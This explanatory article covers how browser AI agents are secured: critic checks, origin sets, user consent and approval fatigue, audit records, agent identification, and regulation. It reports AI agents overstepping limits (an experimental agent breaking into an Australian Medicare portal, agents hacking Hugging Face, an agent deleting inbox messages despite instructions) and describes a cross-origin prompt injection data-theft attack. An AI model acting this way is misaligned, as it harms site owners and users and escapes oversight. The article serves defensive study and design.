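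Origin sets don't restrict what the agent does within an origin it may write to, so they wouldn't stop it from ordering 40 jars of curry paste or accepting the shop's paid membership. They also protect less when a task requires sensitive sites. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the agent needs access to both the mailbox and the bank, and an attacker who controls the email can try to influence what the agent does at the bank. The critic would then have to detect that the payment was wrong.

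### What outside tests have found

Google has not published how often either check succeeds. Parker writes that automated systems attack the agent with malicious test sites and that engineers use the attacks' success rate to guide their changes, but doesn't give the rate. In August 2026, Berschadski (2026) described both checks again in *Future Mode Part 2*, as part of Chrome's auto browse feature, and wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but also gave no figures. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach, so someone will probably look for flaws, but the reward doesn't show how many remain.

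The origin sets were also incomplete at launch. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it put tighter limits on where the agent could act than on what it could read.

Independent tests suggest that this gap mattered. Browsers have long had a same-origin policy, which prevents a page from one origin from reading or changing a page from another. An agent that reads everything on the screen can carry data across that boundary. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). In their attack, a malicious page contains a prompt injection and displays a frame from another site, such as the user's bank. When the user asks for a summary, the agent includes the frame's contents and types the summary into a form that goes to the attacker.

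Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the whole attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions, so the attack could work on them if the prompt injection succeeded. They didn't demonstrate a successful injection on Chrome, so the result shows that its agent could read across origins but doesn't show whether the critic would have stopped the theft. Google may have changed the design since.

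In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agentic browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy, both during ordinary tasks and under attack. An agent that copies a detail from the user's email into a shop's form has moved private data between sites, even if it was only trying to help. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which enforces the policy on the agent itself. They added it to BrowserOS, an open-source browser, and reported that it preserved the agent's usefulness and slowed it only slightly.

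A developer could combine a check that reads the page with one that doesn't, because they are likely to fail in different cases. A critic with no access to the page can stop an email that has nothing to do with the task, even if the page has misled every model that read it. A check that reads the page, like Veer, can find the warranty in the cart. If either check flags a problem, the agent shouldn't proceed until it has resolved it. Both would still miss a charge that appears neither in the proposed action nor on any page the agent has visited.

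## When should an agent ask its user first?

When an agent can't determine from its own checks whether its user wants an action, it can ask. Every question takes the user's time and attention, so the agent should first work out what the user has already agreed to. Users consent by giving the agent a task, by confirming a particular action, or by giving standing permission in advance.

### What each kind of consent covers

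A user who tells an agent, "Buy this kettle for under $40," consents to a task. If the agent finds the kettle at a shop called Hearth and asks, "Pay Hearth $36.50 for one kettle?", the user's yes is a confirmation. If the same user told the agent months ago to keep buying coffee filters without asking, that is a standing permission.

No standard defines how far each kind of consent extends. The table gives a cautious reading.

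| | Task | Confirmation | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "Buy this kettle for under $40" | "Pay Hearth $36.50 for one kettle?" "Yes" | "Reorder filters from Hearth until June, up to $15 a month" |
| Amount | Any total under $40, with delivery and tax | $36.50 | $15 in any month |
| Recipient | Any ordinary seller of that kettle | Hearth | Hearth |
| Site | The site the user named, or any suitable shop if they named none | The checkout where the agent stopped to ask | Hearth's own site |
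| Duration | Until the agent has bought one kettle | This order only | Until June, or until the user withdraws it |

If the price rises to $38 before the agent pays, the user's confirmation no longer applies, because they agreed to $36.50. The task still covers the purchase, so the agent needs a new confirmation only if it needed the first one. At $43, neither the confirmation nor the task covers the purchase. The agent doesn't need to ask again about a change that only helps the user, such as a lower price for the same order.

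A new term can take a purchase beyond what the user agreed to, even when the price falls. Suppose Hearth offers the kettle for $32 to anyone who joins a membership that renews at $8 a month. The user agreed to one payment, so neither the task nor the confirmation covers the membership. Similarly, if Hearth starts selling filters only by subscription, the standing permission doesn't cover the subscription, even at the same monthly cost.

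A standing permission also needs a limit on the total, because an agent limited only to $15 an order could place an order every day. Different kinds of actions can combine too, so an agent allowed to copy files to a folder and to share that folder could publish a private file without exceeding either permission. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests an approval screen designed for this problem. The screen links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

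An agent shouldn't treat a run of approvals as standing permission. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Refusals can also be ambiguous. A user who declines to pay Hearth for a kettle may dislike the shop, the price or the kettle, and the agent should find out which before it tries another seller.

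### What current products ask about

Google's Chrome team designed Chrome's agent to ask the user for confirmation in three situations, as Parker described in December 2025. The agent asks before it opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banking or personal medical sites. It also asks before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step.

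The first trigger is dependable for every site on the list because ordinary code can check an address against it. The third trigger requires Chrome to detect that an action is consequential, and Parker wrote that Google was still improving accuracy on edge cases. A button labelled "Finalize" could be one of them.

ChatGPT relies more on standing permissions for the apps people connect to it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. When ChatGPT asks, the user's options include "Deny", "Allow once" and "Always allow". OpenAI may treat an action as higher-risk if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an invitation, editing a file and making a purchase.

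A user can limit a permission to one connected account, so "Always allow" for a personal mailbox doesn't have to apply to a work one. OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review, and ChatGPT may refuse some sensitive actions without asking. The guide doesn't mention spending caps or end dates, so a user couldn't use these options to set a limit such as "up to $15 a month until June".

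Anthropic's browser agent has three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*:

- In "Manually approve", Claude asks before it acts. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites Claude may use, and Claude then works within it. In the newer panel, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action alone or everything on the site.
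- In "Automatically approve", the newer panel's default, Claude reviews each action for safety and pauses only when it needs the user.
- In "Skip all approvals", Claude doesn't pause, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

Even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow", Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Anthropic prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases, account creation and permanent deletions. The guide doesn't explain what enforces these prohibitions when the user skips all approvals.

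The three products would therefore handle the kettle purchase differently. Chrome's agent should stop at the payment and ask the user, ChatGPT's behaviour would depend on the app and the user's settings, and Claude in Chrome would leave the purchase to the user.

### Who draws the prompt

In these products, the company that makes the agent writes and displays the question. WebMCP's original design gave that job to the website. *WebMCP API Proposal* (Walderman, Nolan and colleagues, 2025) included a function, `requestUserInteraction()`, that a tool could call while running. In its example, a `buyProduct` tool calls the function, the site's script opens a box asking whether to buy the product, and the purchase goes ahead only if the user clicks OK. Cloudflare documents a similar hotel tool, `complete_booking`, which waits until someone selects "Confirm Reservation" on the page.

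A confirmation dialog from the site is useful if the site is honest, because the shop knows the final price and terms better than the agent does. Google (2026) suggests one for purchases. But the shop decides whether to show the dialog and how to word it, and it earns money when the answer is yes. An agent that clicks through pages might also press the confirm button itself, as it might have done with the delete prompts of 2005.

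The agent may not know whether the site asked the user for confirmation. At a W3C meeting in May 2026, Brandon Walderman of Microsoft explained that the page handles the interaction with the user and the agent receives only the result. If `buyProduct` reports a completed purchase, the agent can't tell whether the user clicked OK or the site never asked. Participants also worried that malicious pages would demand the user's attention too often. Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see the interaction.

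In June, Walderman proposed replacing `requestUserInteraction()` with `requestUserInput()`, which would have three modes. In "interactive" mode, the page would still collect the answer. In "form" mode, the agent's software would display a form, and in "url" mode, the user would visit a separate address for sensitive steps, such as entering a password. The W3C group agreed to specify "interactive" mode first and keep discussing the others. When Google updated its Chrome for Developers guidance on 1 September, it still described `requestUserInteraction()` as part of the draft and noted that discussion of how to manage consent across parties was continuing.

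The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between agents and the programs people use to run them, makes the user's program responsible for the prompt shown to the user. That program must identify the agent asking, provide clear ways to decline and cancel, and show the destination before opening an outside address. A browser could apply the same principle to a shop by drawing the prompt itself and presenting the price and terms as the shop's statements.

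A developer should therefore never count a site's report that "the user confirmed" as the user's consent. But the user needs only one prompt instead of two if the agent stops at the checkout and the user presses the shop's own button, because the browser can verify that a person pressed it.

### A rule for asking

The earlier calculation about hints assumed that users catch every mistake when asked. To allow for the mistakes they miss, let *q* be the share that the user catches, *p* the probability that the user doesn't want the action, *L* the loss if the agent takes it anyway, and *c* the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

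*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to book a non-refundable room for $300. There is a 2% chance that the user doesn't want it, the user would catch half of such mistakes if asked, and an interruption costs them the equivalent of $0.50. Asking prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.02 × $300 = $3.00, six times the cost of the interruption, so the agent should ask. If the possible loss were only $1, asking would prevent an expected loss of one cent, so the agent should proceed without asking. With these probabilities and this interruption cost, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $50.

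The loss from a mistake can differ from the price. If the user can cancel the $300 room free of charge, a mistaken booking may take only a few minutes to fix, provided someone notices it in time.

The probability *p* that the user doesn't want an action depends heavily on what they have said. If they typed "Book the non-refundable room for 4 to 6 March", *p* might be 0.1%. Asking them to confirm would then prevent an expected loss of only $0.15 and waste their time. If they said only that the room looks nice, *p* might be 30%, and asking would prevent an expected loss of $45.

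The cost *c* depends on whether the user is there to answer. If a room is likely to sell out while the agent waits, asking could cost more than the $3.00 it saves. The agent can often avoid this delay by asking the likely questions before the user leaves. People may also prefer to answer during a task. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end.

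A developer shouldn't leave the whole decision about when to ask the user to the model that reads web pages. A malicious page that causes the model to make a payment can also cause it to estimate that the user almost certainly wants the payment. Ordinary code can require the agent to ask before any payment, message or deletion that the user hasn't covered with a standing permission, regardless of the model's estimate.

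### How often users catch a mistake

The value of *q* falls when people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 98% of proposed actions if 2% were unwanted.

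In a more direct test from the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and changed one prompt partway through each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

The table applies these rates to the $300 booking, with *p* and *c* as before.

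| Share of mistakes the user catches | Expected loss prevented by asking | Loss above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (assumed above) | $3.00 | $50 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $1.02 | $147 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $0.82 | $184 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $0.30 | $500 |

In the last row, the agent would no longer ask about the booking. But the booking is as risky as before, with an expected loss of $6.00 if the agent proceeds without asking. When the rule fails because *q* is low, the agent needs a better prompt or another safeguard.

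Needless prompts can also make later ones less effective. If 50 trivial questions reduce *q* from 17% to 5%, the expected loss on a later $300 booking rises by $0.72, far less than the $25 cost of the interruptions. If the later action is a $20,000 transfer, the expected loss rises by $48, or nearly a dollar per trivial question.

These rates may be too pessimistic for a browsing agent. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces prompts. A shell command is also harder to read than a price.

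In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, in areas such as email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on automated review by a model, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

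The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The 35 people who used them let through 148 of 245 unwanted actions, or about 60%. The group asked to approve each action blocked 20 percentage points more, which implies that it caught roughly 60% of the unwanted actions, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions.

Standing rules spared participants fewer decisions than might be expected, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions themselves. The study shows that fewer prompts don't automatically make people more careful, but Yan compared whole designs, so it doesn't show why this group approved more.

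The content of a prompt affects whether people read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people were describing their own habits.

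Many approval prompts give the user little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, while more informative formats, such as plans and previews of changes, appear with rarer kinds of approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it permits whatever the script contains.

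Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap must come from users who saw no danger in a plan but wanted a better one. Still, the figures show that people push back when they can see what the agent intends. A browsing agent should therefore describe what an action will do, asking "Pay Hearth $36.50, no refunds?" rather than "Allow click on #buy-now?"

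### The case for fewer prompts

If people miss most dangerous requests, a developer could replace most prompts with automated checks and technical limits. Anthropic's "auto mode" sends each action to a classifier, a model that blocks actions it labels unsafe. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so asking people about everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total to 89.6%.

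Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who used auto mode may have been doing different work. Claude in Chrome now uses the same mechanism, which blocks actions that don't match the user's request, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

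Technical limits work even when nobody is paying attention. A payment card with a $40 limit can't pay for a $400 kettle, even if a malicious page controls the agent and the user approves everything. An instruction to the model is weaker, because the model may not follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

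Defenders of prompts can reply that Anthropic tested commands almost anyone would recognise as dangerous once they read them, whereas many unwanted purchases are safe. A classifier can block a transfer to a stranger, but it can't detect that the user no longer wants the red kettle, and the $40 card will still pay for the wrong one. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, automated review blocked about six percentage points less than individual approval did. That gap is probably too small to be reliable, but it gives no sign of the large advantage the classifier had in coding.

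Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Its strengthened classifier still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research. For work that involves money, important files or messages in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider approving actions manually. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* also tells users to always confirm before Claude handles sensitive or high-risk tasks.

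Limits and classifiers catch different errors than asking the user does, so a developer can use both. Limits and classifiers should handle actions that hardly any user would want, because people are bad at spotting these in a long series of prompts. The agent can then ask only about choices that depend on the user's preferences, and word each question so that the user can answer it from what the prompt shows.

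### Losses that money doesn't measure

Some losses have no sensible dollar value, such as a deleted wedding album or a diagnosis disclosed to an employer. The rule can still work if the loss is measured in interruptions. With *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.5, the agent should ask whenever the user would rather accept 100 interruptions than suffer the loss once. Nearly anyone would accept that many to keep the album, so the agent should ask in that case.

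Many people set limits on an agent's access that they won't relax for convenience. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act with full administrator rights. If a user has set such a limit, the agent should never cross it to avoid interrupting them.

The same dollar loss can harm some users more than others. For someone with $200 left until payday, an unwanted $300 booking could mean a missed rent payment, so *L* is much more than $300. The agent usually doesn't know its user's finances, which is a reason to let users set their own threshold for purchases.

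The rule also gives the wrong answer if the agent counts only its user's losses. Suppose it is about to email 200 people an invitation that has a 1% chance of showing the wrong date. A wrong date would embarrass the user, a loss of perhaps $5, and waste about a dollar's worth of each guest's time. Asking first would prevent an expected loss of $2.05 across everyone, so the agent should ask. But if it counts only the user's share, $0.05, it will send the email without asking.

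At the May meeting of the W3C group designing WebMCP, members discussed hints for consequential actions. Johann Hofmann pointed out that drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, and asked how to treat a calendar invitation that goes to other people. One suggestion was a hint for actions "noticeable by other people". An agent could use that test even when a site supplies no hint.

Asking the user to confirm doesn't get those other people's consent. If a user asks an agent to post an ex-partner's home address on a forum, the user will approve the prompt because they see no mistake to catch. *q* is therefore zero, and the rule gives no reason to ask, however large the harm. The agent should refuse even if the user approves.

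## What should developers build so that people can oversee what the agent does?

A user who answers yes to "Pay Hearth $36.50 for one kettle?" knows what the agent planned to do, but not whether it ordered one kettle or two, or whether the shop charged the price it had shown. To find out, they have to watch the agent work or check a record afterwards. The shop may also want to know whose agent placed the order, and if an agent damages someone's system, the system's owner needs to hear about it.

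### Watching the agent and taking over

Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log while it works in a tab, and the user can stop the task or take it over at any time. In Parker's example of a search for T-shirts, a panel over the shop's page lists what the agent has done so far. At the payment page, the agent pauses and offers a button labelled "Take over task".

A live log helps most while mistakes are still easy to fix. If the user wanted a red kettle and sees in the log that the agent is adding a blue one, they can correct the cart before paying.

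A live log protects users only while they are watching it. Suppose the agent takes a step every four seconds and the user glances at the log once a minute. The agent takes 15 steps between glances, and if one of them sends a payment, the stop button can't reverse it. The log therefore works best alongside confirmations, which make the agent wait for the user's approval before important steps.

When the user takes over, the agent's view of the page also becomes outdated. If the user changes the order from one kettle to two and hands the task back, the agent should read the cart again before it continues. The log should mark which steps the user carried out, so that people can later tell whether the user or the agent added the second kettle.

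### Limits that hold when nobody is watching

Developers can also set limits outside the model. GitHub's MCP server, for example, has a read-only mode that about 17% of users turn on. According to the Model Context Protocol project, no MCP client yet lets users filter tools by their hints, and GitHub's mode is the closest equivalent in production.

The low uptake may just mean that most users want the agent to change things. A developer could still make read-only access the default and allow changes only for tasks that need them, such as buying a kettle but not comparing kettles.

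A read-only agent can still leak private details through the web addresses it requests. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The MCP project describes an attack in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code. A label on any single tool would not have revealed the risk, because it came from the combination.

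The project suggests that software could enforce rules about whole sessions, such as blocking tools that reach the outside world once the agent has read private data. This is harder for a browsing agent, which often has all three capabilities from the start. An agent that reads an invoice in the user's mailbox and then pays it would break the rule during an ordinary task. The developer could split the work, so one session reads the mailbox and passes only the payee, account number and amount to a second session that pays. The second session would never see hidden instructions in the email. But a forged invoice could still supply the wrong account number, so the user would have to check the number.

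Some banks let customers create a virtual card with its own spending cap. Like a standing permission, the cap should limit total spending as well as each payment. It does nothing if the agent pays with another card saved in the user's account at the shop.

Spending caps can also block legitimate purchases. If a hotel adds a $100 deposit to a $300 room charge, a card with a $320 limit will be declined at check-in. Caps limit only spending, so they can't stop an agent from deleting an album or emailing the wrong person.

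### A record of each change

For every request that changes state, the agent's software should record what the site offered, what the user approved, what the agent sent and what the server answered. A record of the kettle purchase might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T09:14:22Z",
  "offered":  { "site": "hearth.example", "action": "Place order",
                "item": "kettle", "quantity": 1, "total": "$36.50" },
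  "approved": { "by": "user",
                "question": "Pay Hearth $36.50 for one kettle?" },
  "sent":     { "method": "POST", "path": "/orders", "quantity": 1 },
  "answered": { "status": 201, "order": "H-5521", "total": "$36.50" }
}
```

If Hearth delivers two kettles, the `sent` entry shows whether the agent ordered two. If the bank statement shows $43, the user can send Hearth its own recorded answer of $36.50. If the connection failed, the record should state that no answer arrived, so the agent knows to check for an existing order before retrying. A plain list of steps might show only that the agent pressed "Place order".

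Ordinary code in the browser or driver should write the record of what the agent did, because a model that misread a page would probably repeat the mistake in its own summary. When the agent calls a WebMCP tool, the browser or driver can record the call and the result, but it may have to watch the browser's traffic to see what the site's code sent.

The record is incomplete even when the software works correctly. A server can confirm an order and also enrol the customer in a membership without mentioning it. The `approved` entry shows that someone pressed yes, but not that they read the question.

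A full set of records also reveals someone's purchases, messages and appointments in detail. The developer can reduce this privacy risk by storing the records on the user's own device, leaving out passwords and card numbers, and letting the user delete them. However, Chrome for Developers advises developers to look for attacks by combining live alerts with later analysis of logs, which gives them a reason to keep some data centrally. They may be able to do much of that with counts, which can show a sudden rise in calls to one tool, without storing what each user bought.

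### Who has to honour the agent's purchases

In the United States, a user may have to honour a purchase that they never saw. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, although New York has its own statute. Under Section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer transactions without reviewing each one.

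Section 14 makes the contract possible, and Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Perplexity's Assistant, though under a different law.

UETA's drafters had simpler programs in mind. A 1999 purchasing program might reorder paper when stock fell below 20 boxes, so its owner had effectively chosen every order in advance. A user who asks a browsing agent to "sort out my trip" has chosen much less in advance. In their comments, the drafters anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

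Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. It covers errors "made by the individual", so it may not help when the user's own agent misreads the page. These rules apply between the user and the shop, and don't settle whether the developer owes the user compensation. A record that separates the agent's mistakes from the shop's would be useful evidence in a dispute with either the shop or the developer.

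### Telling websites which agent is calling

Google-Agent covers agents that run on Google's infrastructure. Their requests carry a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software, that includes "Google-Agent" and a link to an explanation. Google also publishes the network addresses these agents use in `user-triggered-agents.json`, so a site owner who sees the name in the logs can check whether the request came from one of those addresses.

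The check is necessary because anyone can copy the string. TollBit counted nearly 40 companies that help scrapers disguise themselves, for instance by changing addresses or imitating other software. It says Google is more open than most of the AI companies it tracks. But Google's published addresses don't identify an agent that runs in Chrome on a user's computer, because the agent's requests come from the user's network.

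Address lists also work poorly for small developers. Many rent servers from cloud companies, so the addresses may belong to someone else and carry a reputation from earlier tenants. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes signed requests instead. The protocol is commonly called Web Bot Auth, after the IETF working group developing it.

The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an HTTPS address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key from there, checks the signature, and can reuse the key for later requests. A signed order might look like this, with the long values shortened:

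```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: hearth.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E...:
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796428860;
    keyid="ba3e..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:k2qG...:
```

The list in brackets specifies what the signature covers. It must include at least the site's name and the address of the keys. If the agent signs only those, anyone who captures the request can reuse the signature with a different method, path or body on the same site until it expires. For example, an attacker could attach a signature made for reading a price list to an order, but would still need the user's login to place the order in the user's account. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum signature lifetime of 24 hours.

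The example above narrows this considerably by covering the method, the path and a digest of the body, and by expiring after 60 seconds. Meunier and Major make these extra parts optional, partly because most automated traffic consists of GET requests and a mandatory digest would slow down large uploads. An agent's developer should include the extra parts for requests that change state.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the operator is honest or that the user approved the order. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address, because Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

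The protocol is still a working-group draft. It reached that stage on 1 September 2026, according to the document history for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), and the current version expires on 5 March 2027. OpenAI already signs requests from one of its cloud browsers, and Google was experimenting with the identity `agent.bot.goog` by March 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reports. Some deployments still send an older form of the `Signature-Agent` header, which websites may accept.

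### The privacy objection

A site that can recognise every agent can also track agents and discriminate against them. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) warn that this could harm the open web. They propose a way for an agent to show that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is.

In this design, the operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether the agent meets published conditions, such as belonging to a registered company. If it does, the anchor issues an endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it shows that it holds a valid endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing anything else. The site, or a service working with it, then issues a credential with a usage limit. The agent can't use the same endorsement to collect a second credential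 there within a set period.

The site can limit each agent's traffic and require agents to belong to an approved group. It can't use the system to block a particular agent, link its visits or audit its behaviour. The system also makes misuse harder to spot, and an operator could obtain several credentials if registration were cheap. Rescorla and Barnes published this version in July 2026 as an early draft and caution that it has not had significant security analysis.

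The objection is weaker when thousands of customers share one company's agent, because a Web Bot Auth signature identifies the company, not the customer. It is much stronger when someone runs their own agent and publishes its keys on a personal domain, because every site the agent visits could then recognise that person even when they aren't signed in.

A developer can apply different identity requirements to reading and acting. An agent that reads public pages rarely needs a permanent identity, and sites could use anonymous credentials to deal with excessive traffic. When the agent orders a kettle through the user's account, the shop already knows the customer, so hiding the agent's identity adds little privacy and makes a faulty agent harder to trace.

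### The Medicare portal breach

Identification helps a site's owner trace an agent once the owner notices a problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal in Australia, and the agency that ran the portal learned of the breach from OpenAI nearly three months later.

The agent was an experimental internal model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the task was to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble locating them, it found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance system.

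OpenAI's first email to the agency described how the model made the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The model read internal files and created a small test file, so a task that required only reading led to a change on someone else's server. Network controls that limited the agent to approved sites or requests might have prevented this. A read-only login would not have, because the agent used no login.

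Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. The last row comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
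| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face. OpenAI could reconstruct the breach from its records weeks later, but nobody had noticed it at the time. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that other organisations should assume they would miss such behaviour too, unless they monitor their agents as they run.

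Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. The company maintained that it had found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

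Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

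Delaying a report to avoid errors doesn't always work. OpenAI's report contained an important error even after a month. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. For the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI also knew about a hole in the portal that the agency didn't know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Kwon's own conclusion was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

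The month of silence mattered more than the choice of mailbox, though the mailbox added to the delay. The email sat unread for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. A developer should contact the affected organisation's security staff through more than one channel and keep trying until someone confirms receipt. The first notice can be short, as long as it separates what the developer has verified from what it is still checking. It should include the action records so the owner can compare them with the server's logs.

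### What Australia now asks of developers

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, is one of the clearest official statements of what developers owe others after an agent causes harm. It found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both since revealed comparable incidents outside Australia, which makes Orr's contrast between the two companies less convincing.

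By November, Albanese was calling the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". Kwon had already told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

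The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Monitoring, technical limits and action records would help a company show that it had taken such steps. But the proposal applies to the model's developer, and many browsing agents run on a model from another company. If an agent's developer gives the model access to a user's accounts and removes the confirmation step, the model's developer may not know. Legislators would need to decide which company must report an incident, and each company would need records of its own part in it.
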